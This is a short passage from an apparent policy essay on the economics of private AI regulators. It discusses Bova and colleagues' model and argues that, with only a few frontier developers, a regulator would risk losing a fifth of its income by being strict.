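With these numbers, careful regulation is more profitable only if the government finds more than a third of the failures. Bova and colleagues likewise conclude that private regulators need a vigilant government regulator to oversee them.

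Their model also assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, while frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers. If a private regulator earned its income equally from five developers, losing one would cost it a fifth of that income. The government would have to pay the regulator enough to make it willing to take that risk.
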